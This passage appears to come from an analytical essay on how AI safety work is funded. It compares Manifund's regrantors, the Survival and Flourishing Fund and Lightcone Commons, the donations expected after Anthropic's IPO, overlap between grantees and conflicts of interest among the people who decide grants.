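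Lack of time is a weaker objection to Manifund than to SFF. Manifund hoped its regrantors would work five hours a month, or 75 hours over 15 months. At an average of $165,000 per regrantor, that is about $2,200 an hour. SFF's twelve recommenders in 2026 had about 30 hours each and directed an average of $5.3 million, or about $175,000 an hour. Manifund's regrantors may have worked fewer hours than it hoped, but unless they worked very few, they still spent more time per dollar than SFF's recommenders.

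### Regrantors who pay for themselves

The larger change in 2026 is that Manifund wants some regrantors to supply their own money. It said that many of its best regrantors had been employees of AI companies and had good judgment, but until recently could not sell their shares. It now asks such people to cover part of their own budgets. Anyone with at least $50,000 to donate in 2026 can also apply to be a fully self-funded regrantor.

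In return, Manifund does the paperwork. Many donors keep their charitable money in donor-advised funds, accounts that pay out on the donor's recommendation but usually only to established charities. Manifund is a charity, so it can receive money from these accounts and pass it on to an individual, a new group or a company. Donors can also make loans or investments and have the returns paid back into their Manifund accounts. JueYan Zhang's AISTOF, for example, invested $400,000 in the company Equistamp through Manifund.

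Manifund first tried this with Leo Gao, who wanted to fund unusual, ambitious ideas and disliked the incremental work that academic grants favor. Manifund's *find funding fast* reported that he had made ten grants of $10,000 each, mainly for technical AI safety. One person started the program in a day, without persuading a donor or foundation.

Manifund has not published the amount it raised for the 2026 regrantors in its funder bulletin, and its index of regrants ends in June. According to the November 1 bulletin, $7.05 million had gone through the platform to about 167 projects in 2026, up from $6 million in all of 2025. AISTOF's grants through Manifund rose from $1.75 million to $2.77 million over the same period, which accounts for nearly all of the increase. Regrantors gave about $840,000 in the first half of 2026, so most of the money came by other routes.

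Some of the same people also made decisions for new schemes, which added a donor or a new way to apply but very few new judges. Abramovitch leads the Falcon Fund, which had $500,000 to give away and had awarded $140,000 in five grants by late September. Kidd, Leech and Abramovitch were the first reviewers for grantmaking.ai, which Manifund hosts and the donor Anton Makiievskyi funded. According to Manifund, grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants.

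Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in July 2026, is a much larger attempt to attract new donors. Its fifteen evaluators include only two people from Manifund's wish list, Habryka and Ngo. The launch post's tentative list of funders included about $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others gave as much, about $5 million from Moskovitz, and at least $5 million from two anonymous donors. Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for about 62% of the money on that list. By November, Lightcone Commons had not named the donors for the rest of the $45 million it expected to grant.

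A few smaller programs also spread decisions beyond the main funders. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that let people correct them, awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Scott Alexander's grant program covers every subject and uses volunteer evaluators and outside funders. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) reports that the program funded 42 of 654 applications. Most of the grants were unrelated to AI, but $65,000 went to Good Ancestors Australia, an AI safety policy group that grew out of work Alexander had funded in 2021. Alexander is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons.

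### The expected wave of donations

Employees of AI companies might donate far more than these programs handle. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in early 2026 that Anthropic was letting current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. All seven founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, worth about $37.8 billion at the company's $380 billion valuation. That was nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever given. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

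Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* valued the company at $1.5 trillion and the founders' pledge at $112 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reported TechCrunch's estimates for the employees' pledges, the company's matching donations and a new company fund. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* described how Anthropic would run that fund and gave the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake.

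| Source of money | Estimated value | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion | Each founder |
| Other Anthropic employees | about $23 billion | Each employee |
| Anthropic's matching donations | about $53 billion | Presumably the same employees |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | about $80 billion | The company |
| OpenAI Foundation | about $130 billion (October 2025) | The foundation |

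These figures should not be added together, because they use different dates and share prices and the founders may also have used the matching program. They also depend heavily on the share price. TechCrunch's three estimates total $156 billion at about $95 a share, but about $136 billion at the offering price of $83. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reported that the shares had fallen below the offering price by November 24.

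The promises vary in strength. The company adds $3 to each dollar given by longer-serving employees and $1 to each dollar given by newer ones, but only if they go ahead with the donation. The founders can back out entirely (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Most employees could not sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, so little of this money could have reached AI safety groups in 2026. The more modest pledges are older. Dagens PS cites a Financial Times count of more than 60 current and former employees who had promised at least 10% of their income to charity.

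Much less information is available about OpenAI's staff. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) reported that the company had allowed current and former employees to donate their shares for the first time since 2022. The company gave them only a short time to decide. Some early employees could give millions of dollars, but the article does not estimate the total.

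It is also unclear how much would go to AI safety. Employees can choose any charity, and global health and animal welfare groups also hope for donations. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that groups associated with effective altruism and AI safety research would probably benefit. If 13% of the $76 billion in employee pledges and matching went to AI safety over ten years, that would be about $1 billion a year, as much as Coefficient Giving planned to give in 2026.

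### Independent donors with one employer

Whether the new donations would end reliance on one funder depends on how independently the donors choose grants. Adding $1 billion a year to the funders' 2026 plans would raise the effective number of funders from 3.0 to 3.8 if the donors acted as one, or to 7.1 if 100 donors each gave $10 million and decided independently.

There is a good case for the higher figure. The employees own their shares personally, and neither Moskovitz nor Tallinn can overrule them. They can support groups that Coefficient Giving has stopped funding, as Manifund's regrantors did with Lightcone, and some know a lot about the technical problems that grantees work on. Once a donor-advised fund has sold the donated shares, the money no longer depends on how the company does, unlike the grants that disappeared when FTX collapsed.

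But until then, the gifts all depend on one share price, and a crisis at Anthropic would reduce them all at once. The donors also share a professional circle with each other and with the dominant funder. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined. Employees with little time to investigate charities will probably ask colleagues or existing grantmakers where to give. Manifund's wish list is also weighted toward Anthropic, with six people who work there, one at Google DeepMind and nobody identified as working at OpenAI, though in 2025 Manifund had wanted regrantors from competing companies.

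The conflict of interest is harder to fix. Some AI safety groups test Anthropic's models, rate its conduct or campaign to slow its work, and a successful campaign could reduce the value of a donor's remaining shares. An employee may want such groups to exist and still give to groups that pose less of a conflict. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told The New Indian Express that charities tend to change their programs to match the available funding. Lewars described the same pressure from Coefficient Giving, but that foundation does not sell the technology its grantees criticize.

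Anthropic's own fund raises this problem most directly. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so it has no legal minimum for annual payouts and doesn't have to publish its tax returns as a foundation does. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. The fund's first commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers.

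Other funders have set rules to protect their independence. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that it would by default donate its stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants would not affect its own finances. An organization that wants to criticize AI companies without taking their employees' money will therefore still have to rely mostly on the older donors, of which Coefficient Giving is by far the largest.

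## Whether different people and different work were funded

The older programs' grant lists are the best evidence on whether having more people choose grants leads to different grants. SFF publishes the amount it recommends for each grantee, Manifund publishes every regrant with the regrantor's name, and Open Philanthropy kept a public database of its grants. Comparing grantee names across these lists shows how often the programs funded the same groups.

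Comparing names across lists is a crude method, because a project can appear under its own name on one list and its parent organization's on another. SFF, for example, lists AI Digest as Sage Future. Most of SFF's entries also give the purpose only as "general support". A missing name can mean that a funder rejected a project, never heard of it or never received an application. A match is therefore fairly good evidence that both programs wanted to fund the same group, but a missing name is weak evidence that only one of them would have funded it.

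### Grantees in common

Six of the 20 projects that received the most from Manifund's regrantors in the 2025 cycle also appear among the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 88 recommendations for 2025. Those six received $680,000, or 44% of the $1,535,000 that went to the 20. Manifund's full index for the cycle, which also lists 88 projects, adds two more matches, the AI Futures Project and Metaculus. The eight matching projects received 35% of the total for the full index. The table combines Manifund's index with SFF's recommendations, in thousands of dollars.

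| Grantee | Manifund regrants | SFF 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 365 | 103 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 135 | 1,311 |
| AI Digest (Sage Future) | 97 | 170 |
| Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML) | 30 | 83 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | 28 | 783 |
| PIBBSS | 25 | 1,014 |
| AI Futures Project | 15 | 2,035 |
| Metaculus | 1 | 750 |
| Total | 696 | 6,249 |

Forethought is the clearest case of disagreement between the two programs. It received something from each of SFF's three tracks and from SFF's synthetic mean, but the total was only $103,000. Five regrantors then gave it more than three times as much.

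Regrantors mostly funded the shared grantees after SFF did. SFF announced its awards before the end of 2025, and at least $443,000 of the $696,000 in regrants came in 2026. Some regrants may have drawn more money from SFF's donor, Jaan Tallinn. He had pledged to match outside donations to Tarbell, PIBBSS and CaML dollar for dollar until June 30, 2026, and all three received their regrants in the eight months before that deadline. If those regrants qualified for the match, $83,000 from regrantors brought in another $83,000 from Tallinn.

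The other 80 projects, which received $1.29 million, are better evidence that regrantors chose differently. The largest were the Sydney research group Lyptus ($150,000), the training organization Apart Research ($115,000) and the film about gradual disempowerment ($100,000). Part of the difference comes from grant size. According to an earlier edition of Manifund's funder bulletin, Coefficient Giving made 226 grants in 2025, SFF made 89, and 234 were made through Manifund. The average grant was about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving, $390,000 at SFF and $26,000 at Manifund. A funder whose grants average $1.8 million will rarely consider paying for a student's trip to a conference, even if it thinks the student is promising.

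Some of the regrants that Manifund is proudest of also overlapped with other funders' grants in 2023. Timaeus, Apollo Research and apparently Joseph Bloom are on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's joint list with Lightspeed. Those three received $503,000 of the $741,000 that regrantors gave to the seven successes Manifund chose. Lightspeed recommended money for Bloom and Timaeus only in its second tranche, so the regrantors probably funded both first.

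### Paid before, after or never

A complete comparison would require checking every grant against the dominant funder's whole database, and would still miss money that funder persuaded other donors to give. The nine cases below all have dealings with the dominant funder on record, so they lean toward groups that became successful or controversial.

| Grantee | Support from the distributed programs | Dominant funder |
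|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5M from an FTX regrantor, 2022 | Paid before, in 2020 |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 from Manifund regrantors, 2023 | Paid before |
| Epoch AI | $200,000 from a Manifund regrantor | Also a funder |
| FAR AI | SFF and Lightspeed, 2023; SFF, 2025 | Also a main funder |
| Timaeus | $143,000 from Manifund regrantors, 2023; SFF | Paid after |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000 from Manifund regrantors, 2023–2024 | Paid after |
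| Forethought | $365,000 from Manifund regrantors, 2026; SFF | Recommended it to other donors |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | SFF and Manifund regrantors | Paid before, then stopped |
| SaferAI | Lightspeed, Manifund and SFF | Never: it could not take the money |

A second funder can matter little to a large grantee such as FAR AI. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the group won more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, with Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its principal supporters. SFF's $919,000 was at most about 3% of that total. FAR AI needed just under $2.9 million from others to collect all of SFF's matching pledge, which was less than a tenth of what it had already raised.

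Forethought is harder to classify. It told donors that Coefficient Giving and Longview had evaluated and endorsed it and were pitching it to their own donors, so the regrantors were backing a group whose work the dominant funder's staff already liked. Manifund had written in 2025 that neither it nor its donors wanted to pay for things Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded. The Forethought grants met that standard only if the other donors were unlikely to fund the group.

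Timaeus moved to funding from Open Philanthropy, the dominant funder, before merging into Resolution. Open Philanthropy's grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses, about 2.6 times the total Manifund reports that Timaeus raised in 2023.

These cases, together with Gavin Leech's review of AI safety research, cover about a quarter of the $5.1 million that Manifund's regrantors have given since 2023. Of the $5.1 million, only $190,000 (4%) went to projects that the dominant funder later paid for. About $535,000 (10%) went to groups it was already funding, $365,000 (7%) to Forethought, and $235,000 (5%) to groups that it had dropped or that could not take its money. The other three quarters is mostly small grants, and the dominant funder may never have considered most of them.

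### What the money paid for

The next table assigns one subject to each of the 20 largest grantees in each 2025 program, based on the grantee's name, its stated purpose and what it is best known for. SFF's top 20 received $20.1 million, 58% of its round, and Manifund's top 20 received 77% of the regrants.

| Subject | SFF | Manifund |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy and strategy | 38% | 24% |
| Technical research and theory | 17% | 28% |
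| Journalism, film and other public communication | 15% | 19% |
| Training, shared infrastructure and career support | 12% | 22% |
| Other, including biosecurity and fertility | 18% | 7% |

Several of these classifications are debatable. MIRI counts as public communication because of its book on the danger of AI, and Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI behavior, counts as technical research. If both counted as policy, policy's share of SFF funding would be 52%. All of Manifund's 24% went to Forethought. SFF mostly funded policy groups with salaried staff, and a regrantor with $100,000 can do little for such a group.

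The clearest example of the programs funding work that the dominant funder mostly would not is theory, especially agent foundations. In 2025 SFF recommended about $1.67 million, 5% of the round, for seven grants largely for this kind of work. The recipients included the Agent Foundations Field Network, the Eisenstat Research Program and the independent researchers John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor. In 2023 Lightspeed gave about 9% of its money to three theoretical projects, one of them Payor's. Manifund's regrantors gave 6% to research on acausal interactions and a project on world models. The three programs had different evaluators, although Tallinn paid for two of them.

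Interpretability received less than one might expect. Seven Lightspeed grants have the word in their titles, and they total $413,000, or 4% of the round. In Manifund's 2025 cycle, projects clearly about interpretability, such as the software tools TransformerLens and SAELens, received about $35,000, under 2% of the cycle's funding. Companies and larger funders were presumably paying for much more of this work by then.

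Regrantors were more willing to pay for attempts to reach the public. Besides the film, they funded a musical about AI safety, a documentary, a TikTok channel, videos on the risk of extinction and a persuasion campaign for a treaty between the United States and China. Together with the new nonprofit Evitable, these received about $148,000, or 7% of the cycle's funding. Most of the grants were $10,000 or less, so they show that regrantors were willing to try public campaigning, but not that they made it a priority.

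Less than 4% of the regrants went to work with no clear connection to AI, such as organ donation and videos on free speech in Britain. SFF's share for other causes was about 14%.

### Who received it

SFF's 2025 list contains few newcomers. At least 23 of its 88 recommendations were for groups or people on the 2023 joint list with Lightspeed, and they accounted for $13.2 million, or 38% of the money. These figures understate how many grantees had been funded before, because they cover only one earlier season. ALLFED, for example, received SFF money in 2021, and MIRI received some in 2024.

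The three independent researchers that SFF named in 2025 were not beginners either. Payor had received a Lightspeed grant in 2023, and by late 2024 Wentworth and Lorell had long-term places at Lighthaven, Lightcone's campus in Berkeley. The other programs were much more open to beginners. FTX's regrantors paid students for summer research, Lightspeed supported dozens of individuals, and Manifund's regrantors paid for conference trips, a $32,000 career change and small software projects.

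Location records are patchy. Eleven of SFF's 2025 grantees are clearly outside the United States, judging by their names, their hosts' legal form or, for SaferAI, its known base in France. They received $3.1 million, or 9%. Counting nine more, including the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain and the ILINA Program in Kenya, raises the share to about 17%, half of which went to Britain. About a quarter of the money in Manifund's 2025 regrants went outside the United States if Forethought, which works from Oxford, is included. Without it, the share was about 8%, nearly all of it for Lyptus.

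These figures give some support for the claim that the programs reached think tanks that did not want to look American, a gap Benjamin Todd had pointed out in 2024, but little for the hope that regrantors would bring in people from unfamiliar countries. Apart from the money for Lyptus, every regrant whose title mentions a foreign place was for $12,000 or less. These include regrants for an AI governance exchange focused on China, a conference in New Zealand and a German AI safety group.

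### Deciders and grantees

Many of the people who distributed this money also worked for organizations that received it. The amounts below come from SFF's 2025 round unless the table lists another program.

| Decider | Programs they decided for | Own organization's funding |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | SFF, Long-Term Future Fund, Lightspeed, Lightcone Commons | Lightcone: $1,311,000 |
| Adam Gleave | Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund | FAR AI: $919,000 |
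| Dan Hendrycks | Manifund | Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund: $1,061,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | Manifund, grantmaking.ai | MATS: $289,000 |
| Thomas Larsen and Lauren Mangla | Manifund | AI Futures Project: $2,035,000 |
| Joel Becker | Manifund | METR: $548,000 |
| Gavin Leech | Manifund, grantmaking.ai | Arb Research: $133,900 (Lightspeed) |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Manifund | Apollo Research: $277,169 (Lightspeed) |
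| Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares | SFF | MIRI: $1,607,000 |

Manifund's 2025 announcement listed Mangla at Constellation, but she describes herself on the site as chief operating officer of the AI Futures Project, which received the largest recommendation in SFF's round. Others helped decide grants for several programs but had no grantee of their own on these lists. Scott Alexander has advised SFF and Lightcone Commons and runs his own grants, and Richard Ngo was a Manifund regrantor before joining Lightcone Commons.

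Six of the 12 people who made nearly all of Manifund's 2025 regrants worked at organizations that Tallinn had funded through SFF or Lightspeed: Becker, Kidd, Leech, Mangla, Larsen and Hobbhahn. They directed 51% of the money. Adding Austin Chen of Manifund, which received about $400,000 from SFF in 2023, raises the share to 56%. Neel Nanda, who directed more than anyone else, had no such tie through his employer. These ties don't mean that the regrantors favored Tallinn's grantees in return.

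A few people also chose who made the grant decisions: Tallinn at SFF, Lightcone and its donors at Lightspeed, and the staff and one anonymous donor at Manifund in 2023. People they didn't know could apply to Manifund or send a suggestion, but invitation was the usual route.

The cost of this overlap depends on how similar the deciders' mistakes are. Suppose $n$ people judge the same applicants, and any two people's errors have correlation $\rho$. Averaging their opinions is then only as informative as averaging this many independent opinions:

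$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

If recommenders' judgments have a correlation of 0.3, twelve recommenders provide as much information as 2.8 independent ones, and a hundred provide as much as 3.3. Nobody has measured the correlation in AI safety, and the formula applies to averaged judgments, whereas regrantors act alone. But it shows why adding people from the same circle soon adds little information.

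### The case for deciders who know the applicants

Manifund defends this arrangement by comparing it to startups, where founders who sell their companies often become investors and choose which new startups to fund. It argues that budgets should likewise go to people with good records in AI safety. It describes a budget as something like a reward for past work, and a regrantor's dollars as votes that give more influence to people with good judgment.

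The argument is strongest for new projects. When Evan Hubinger backed Timaeus, its founders had little work to show, but he had mentored one of them. A professional grantmaker without that experience would have had to rely on references, quite possibly including one from Hubinger. Because the field is so small, excluding everyone with ties to the applicants would also exclude most people who can judge a research plan.

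Regrantors differ from investors in how their judgment is tested, and this is the difference that matters most for diversity. An investor with bad judgment loses money even if all their friends agree with them, but a regrantor is judged mostly by the opinions of other people in the field, so a widely shared mistake can get them a larger budget.

Personal networks may also matter less than their defenders suppose. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker wrote that his network had been largely unimportant in 2023. He found one grant by asking his contacts for recommendations, and only his grant to Robert Long depended on private knowledge he would have had anyway. He suspected that talking in person mattered more than having a list of talented contacts, that he had been unusually isolated that year, and that part of a $50,000 budget was too little for the recommendations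 he received. By 2026, when he had worked at METR, colleagues' opinions were a major influence on his $150,000 grant to Lyptus. Contacts helped him once he had a larger budget and saw such people every day, but seeing them daily also made his judgment less independent of theirs.

SFF bars recommenders from decisions about groups they are close to, whereas Manifund usually lets regrantors fund people they know and publishes the connection. Hendrycks could therefore give Manifund money to his own center's projects, which SFF's rule would have prevented. Manifund's rule keeps the best-informed person involved in the decision, and outsiders can see the connection and give the grant less weight because of it.

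### Lightcone after its exit grant

Lightcone is the best test of whether these programs could replace the dominant funder. Open Philanthropy had recommended $4.5 million over two years for Lightcone's general work, including LessWrong and its offices. Its 2023 recommendation was a third smaller, at $2.96 million over two years, and included the exit grant for work other than LessWrong and new projects. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from some subjects, which ended support for LessWrong too.

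*(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising appeal from late 2024, says that Open Philanthropy could no longer use Good Ventures' money for groups involved in almost any "rationality community building", even as a fraction of their work. It also claims that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong well worth funding. Lightcone had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with Moskovitz's remark that he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgment.

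FTX's money was gone too. Lightcone returned about half of what the FTX Future Fund had given it and spent another 15% of the total on legal fees. It had bought a hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million turning it into Lighthaven while FTX was encouraging it to expand quickly. In 2023 it cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million. The cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave it $1 million that year, outside the distributed programs.

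SFF's recommendations for Lightcone rose from $410,000 in the second half of 2023 to $514,000 in 2024 and $1,311,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure overstates what Lightcone could collect. Tallinn and SFF's sister organization had provided $1.7 million for Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate, mostly as an advance. Tallinn planned to withhold half of each later recommendation until $1.29 million had been repaid. If that still applied in 2025, that year's award provided at most about $655,000 in new money.

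The award also included a $500,000 pledge that paid 25 cents per outside dollar, so Lightcone needed $2 million from others to claim it in full. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) showed $1,457,155 raised toward a $2 million goal. If all of that counted, it would release about $364,000 of the pledge, or $182,000 after the deduction.

The four Manifund regrantors' $135,000 was about 7% of the $2 million Lightcone said it needed for the year. Two of the four, Mangla and Larsen, worked at the AI Futures Project, and Lightcone had helped build the website for that project's best-known report, *AI 2027*. Both regrantors disclosed the connection. Together, SFF and the regrantors could supply about $790,000, roughly half of the $1.48 million a year that Open Philanthropy's last grant provided. Private donors had to cover much of the rest.

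Lightcone's closeness to the new programs also cost it money. Lightcone says that about half of SFF's recommenders had historically been recused from decisions about it because of friendships. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself in 2021, and a similar recusal might explain why the Freedom Track, on which he sat, gave Lightcone only $26,000 in 2025. Habryka did as much as anyone to create alternatives to Open Philanthropy, but he was among the people least able to use them. He had been uncomfortable seeking money from Lightspeed because Lightcone ran it. As of late 2024, Lightcone had also never applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which he helped manage, or to the EA Infrastructure Fund, though the latter gave it money in 2025.

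People at several funders already rated Lightcone highly, so it needed a donor whom Good Ventures could not overrule rather than someone with an unusual opinion to discover it. Tallinn was that donor, and he also paid for most of the FTX settlement. Lightcone went from three large institutional funders in 2022 to one, plus many private donors.

### Scouts or an alternative

These programs could reduce the harm of depending on one funder in two ways. They could find good projects early so that the dominant funder can support them later, or they could pay for work that the dominant funder rejects or cannot fund. The first role calls for grantmakers who share the dominant funder's taste, while the second calls for grantmakers whose taste differs.

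Manifund's case for regranting leans toward scouting. Its *Regranting in 2026* (2026) treats a later grant from Coefficient Giving as proof that an early one succeeded. Timaeus and ChinaTalk fit that pattern, but Apollo does not, because the dominant funder had already funded it. Later support from the dominant funder is on record for only 4% of regranted money. The case for scouting also needs evidence that the larger funder learned something from the scout. In the best-documented example, which is minor, an Open Philanthropy employee noticed Leech's project through a Manifund post and helped to get it $5,000.

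More money went to work that the dominant funder would not or could not pay for. In SFF's 2025 round, Lightcone, SaferAI and the seven theoretical grantees received about $3.3 million, or 10% of the total. The true share could be larger, since many rejections never become public, or smaller, since Open Philanthropy turned down most but not all agent foundations work and some of the theorists may never have applied for its funding.

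Most of the large grants did not fund different people or different work. They went to organizations such as FAR AI, Epoch and Forethought, which staff at Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder, already supported or recommended. A second funder mainly gives these grantees faster funding and some security. The security is limited because SFF's whole 2025 round was less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving gave that year. If Coefficient Giving dropped a subject on which it spent $50 million a year, SFF could not replace that money even if it stopped funding everything else.
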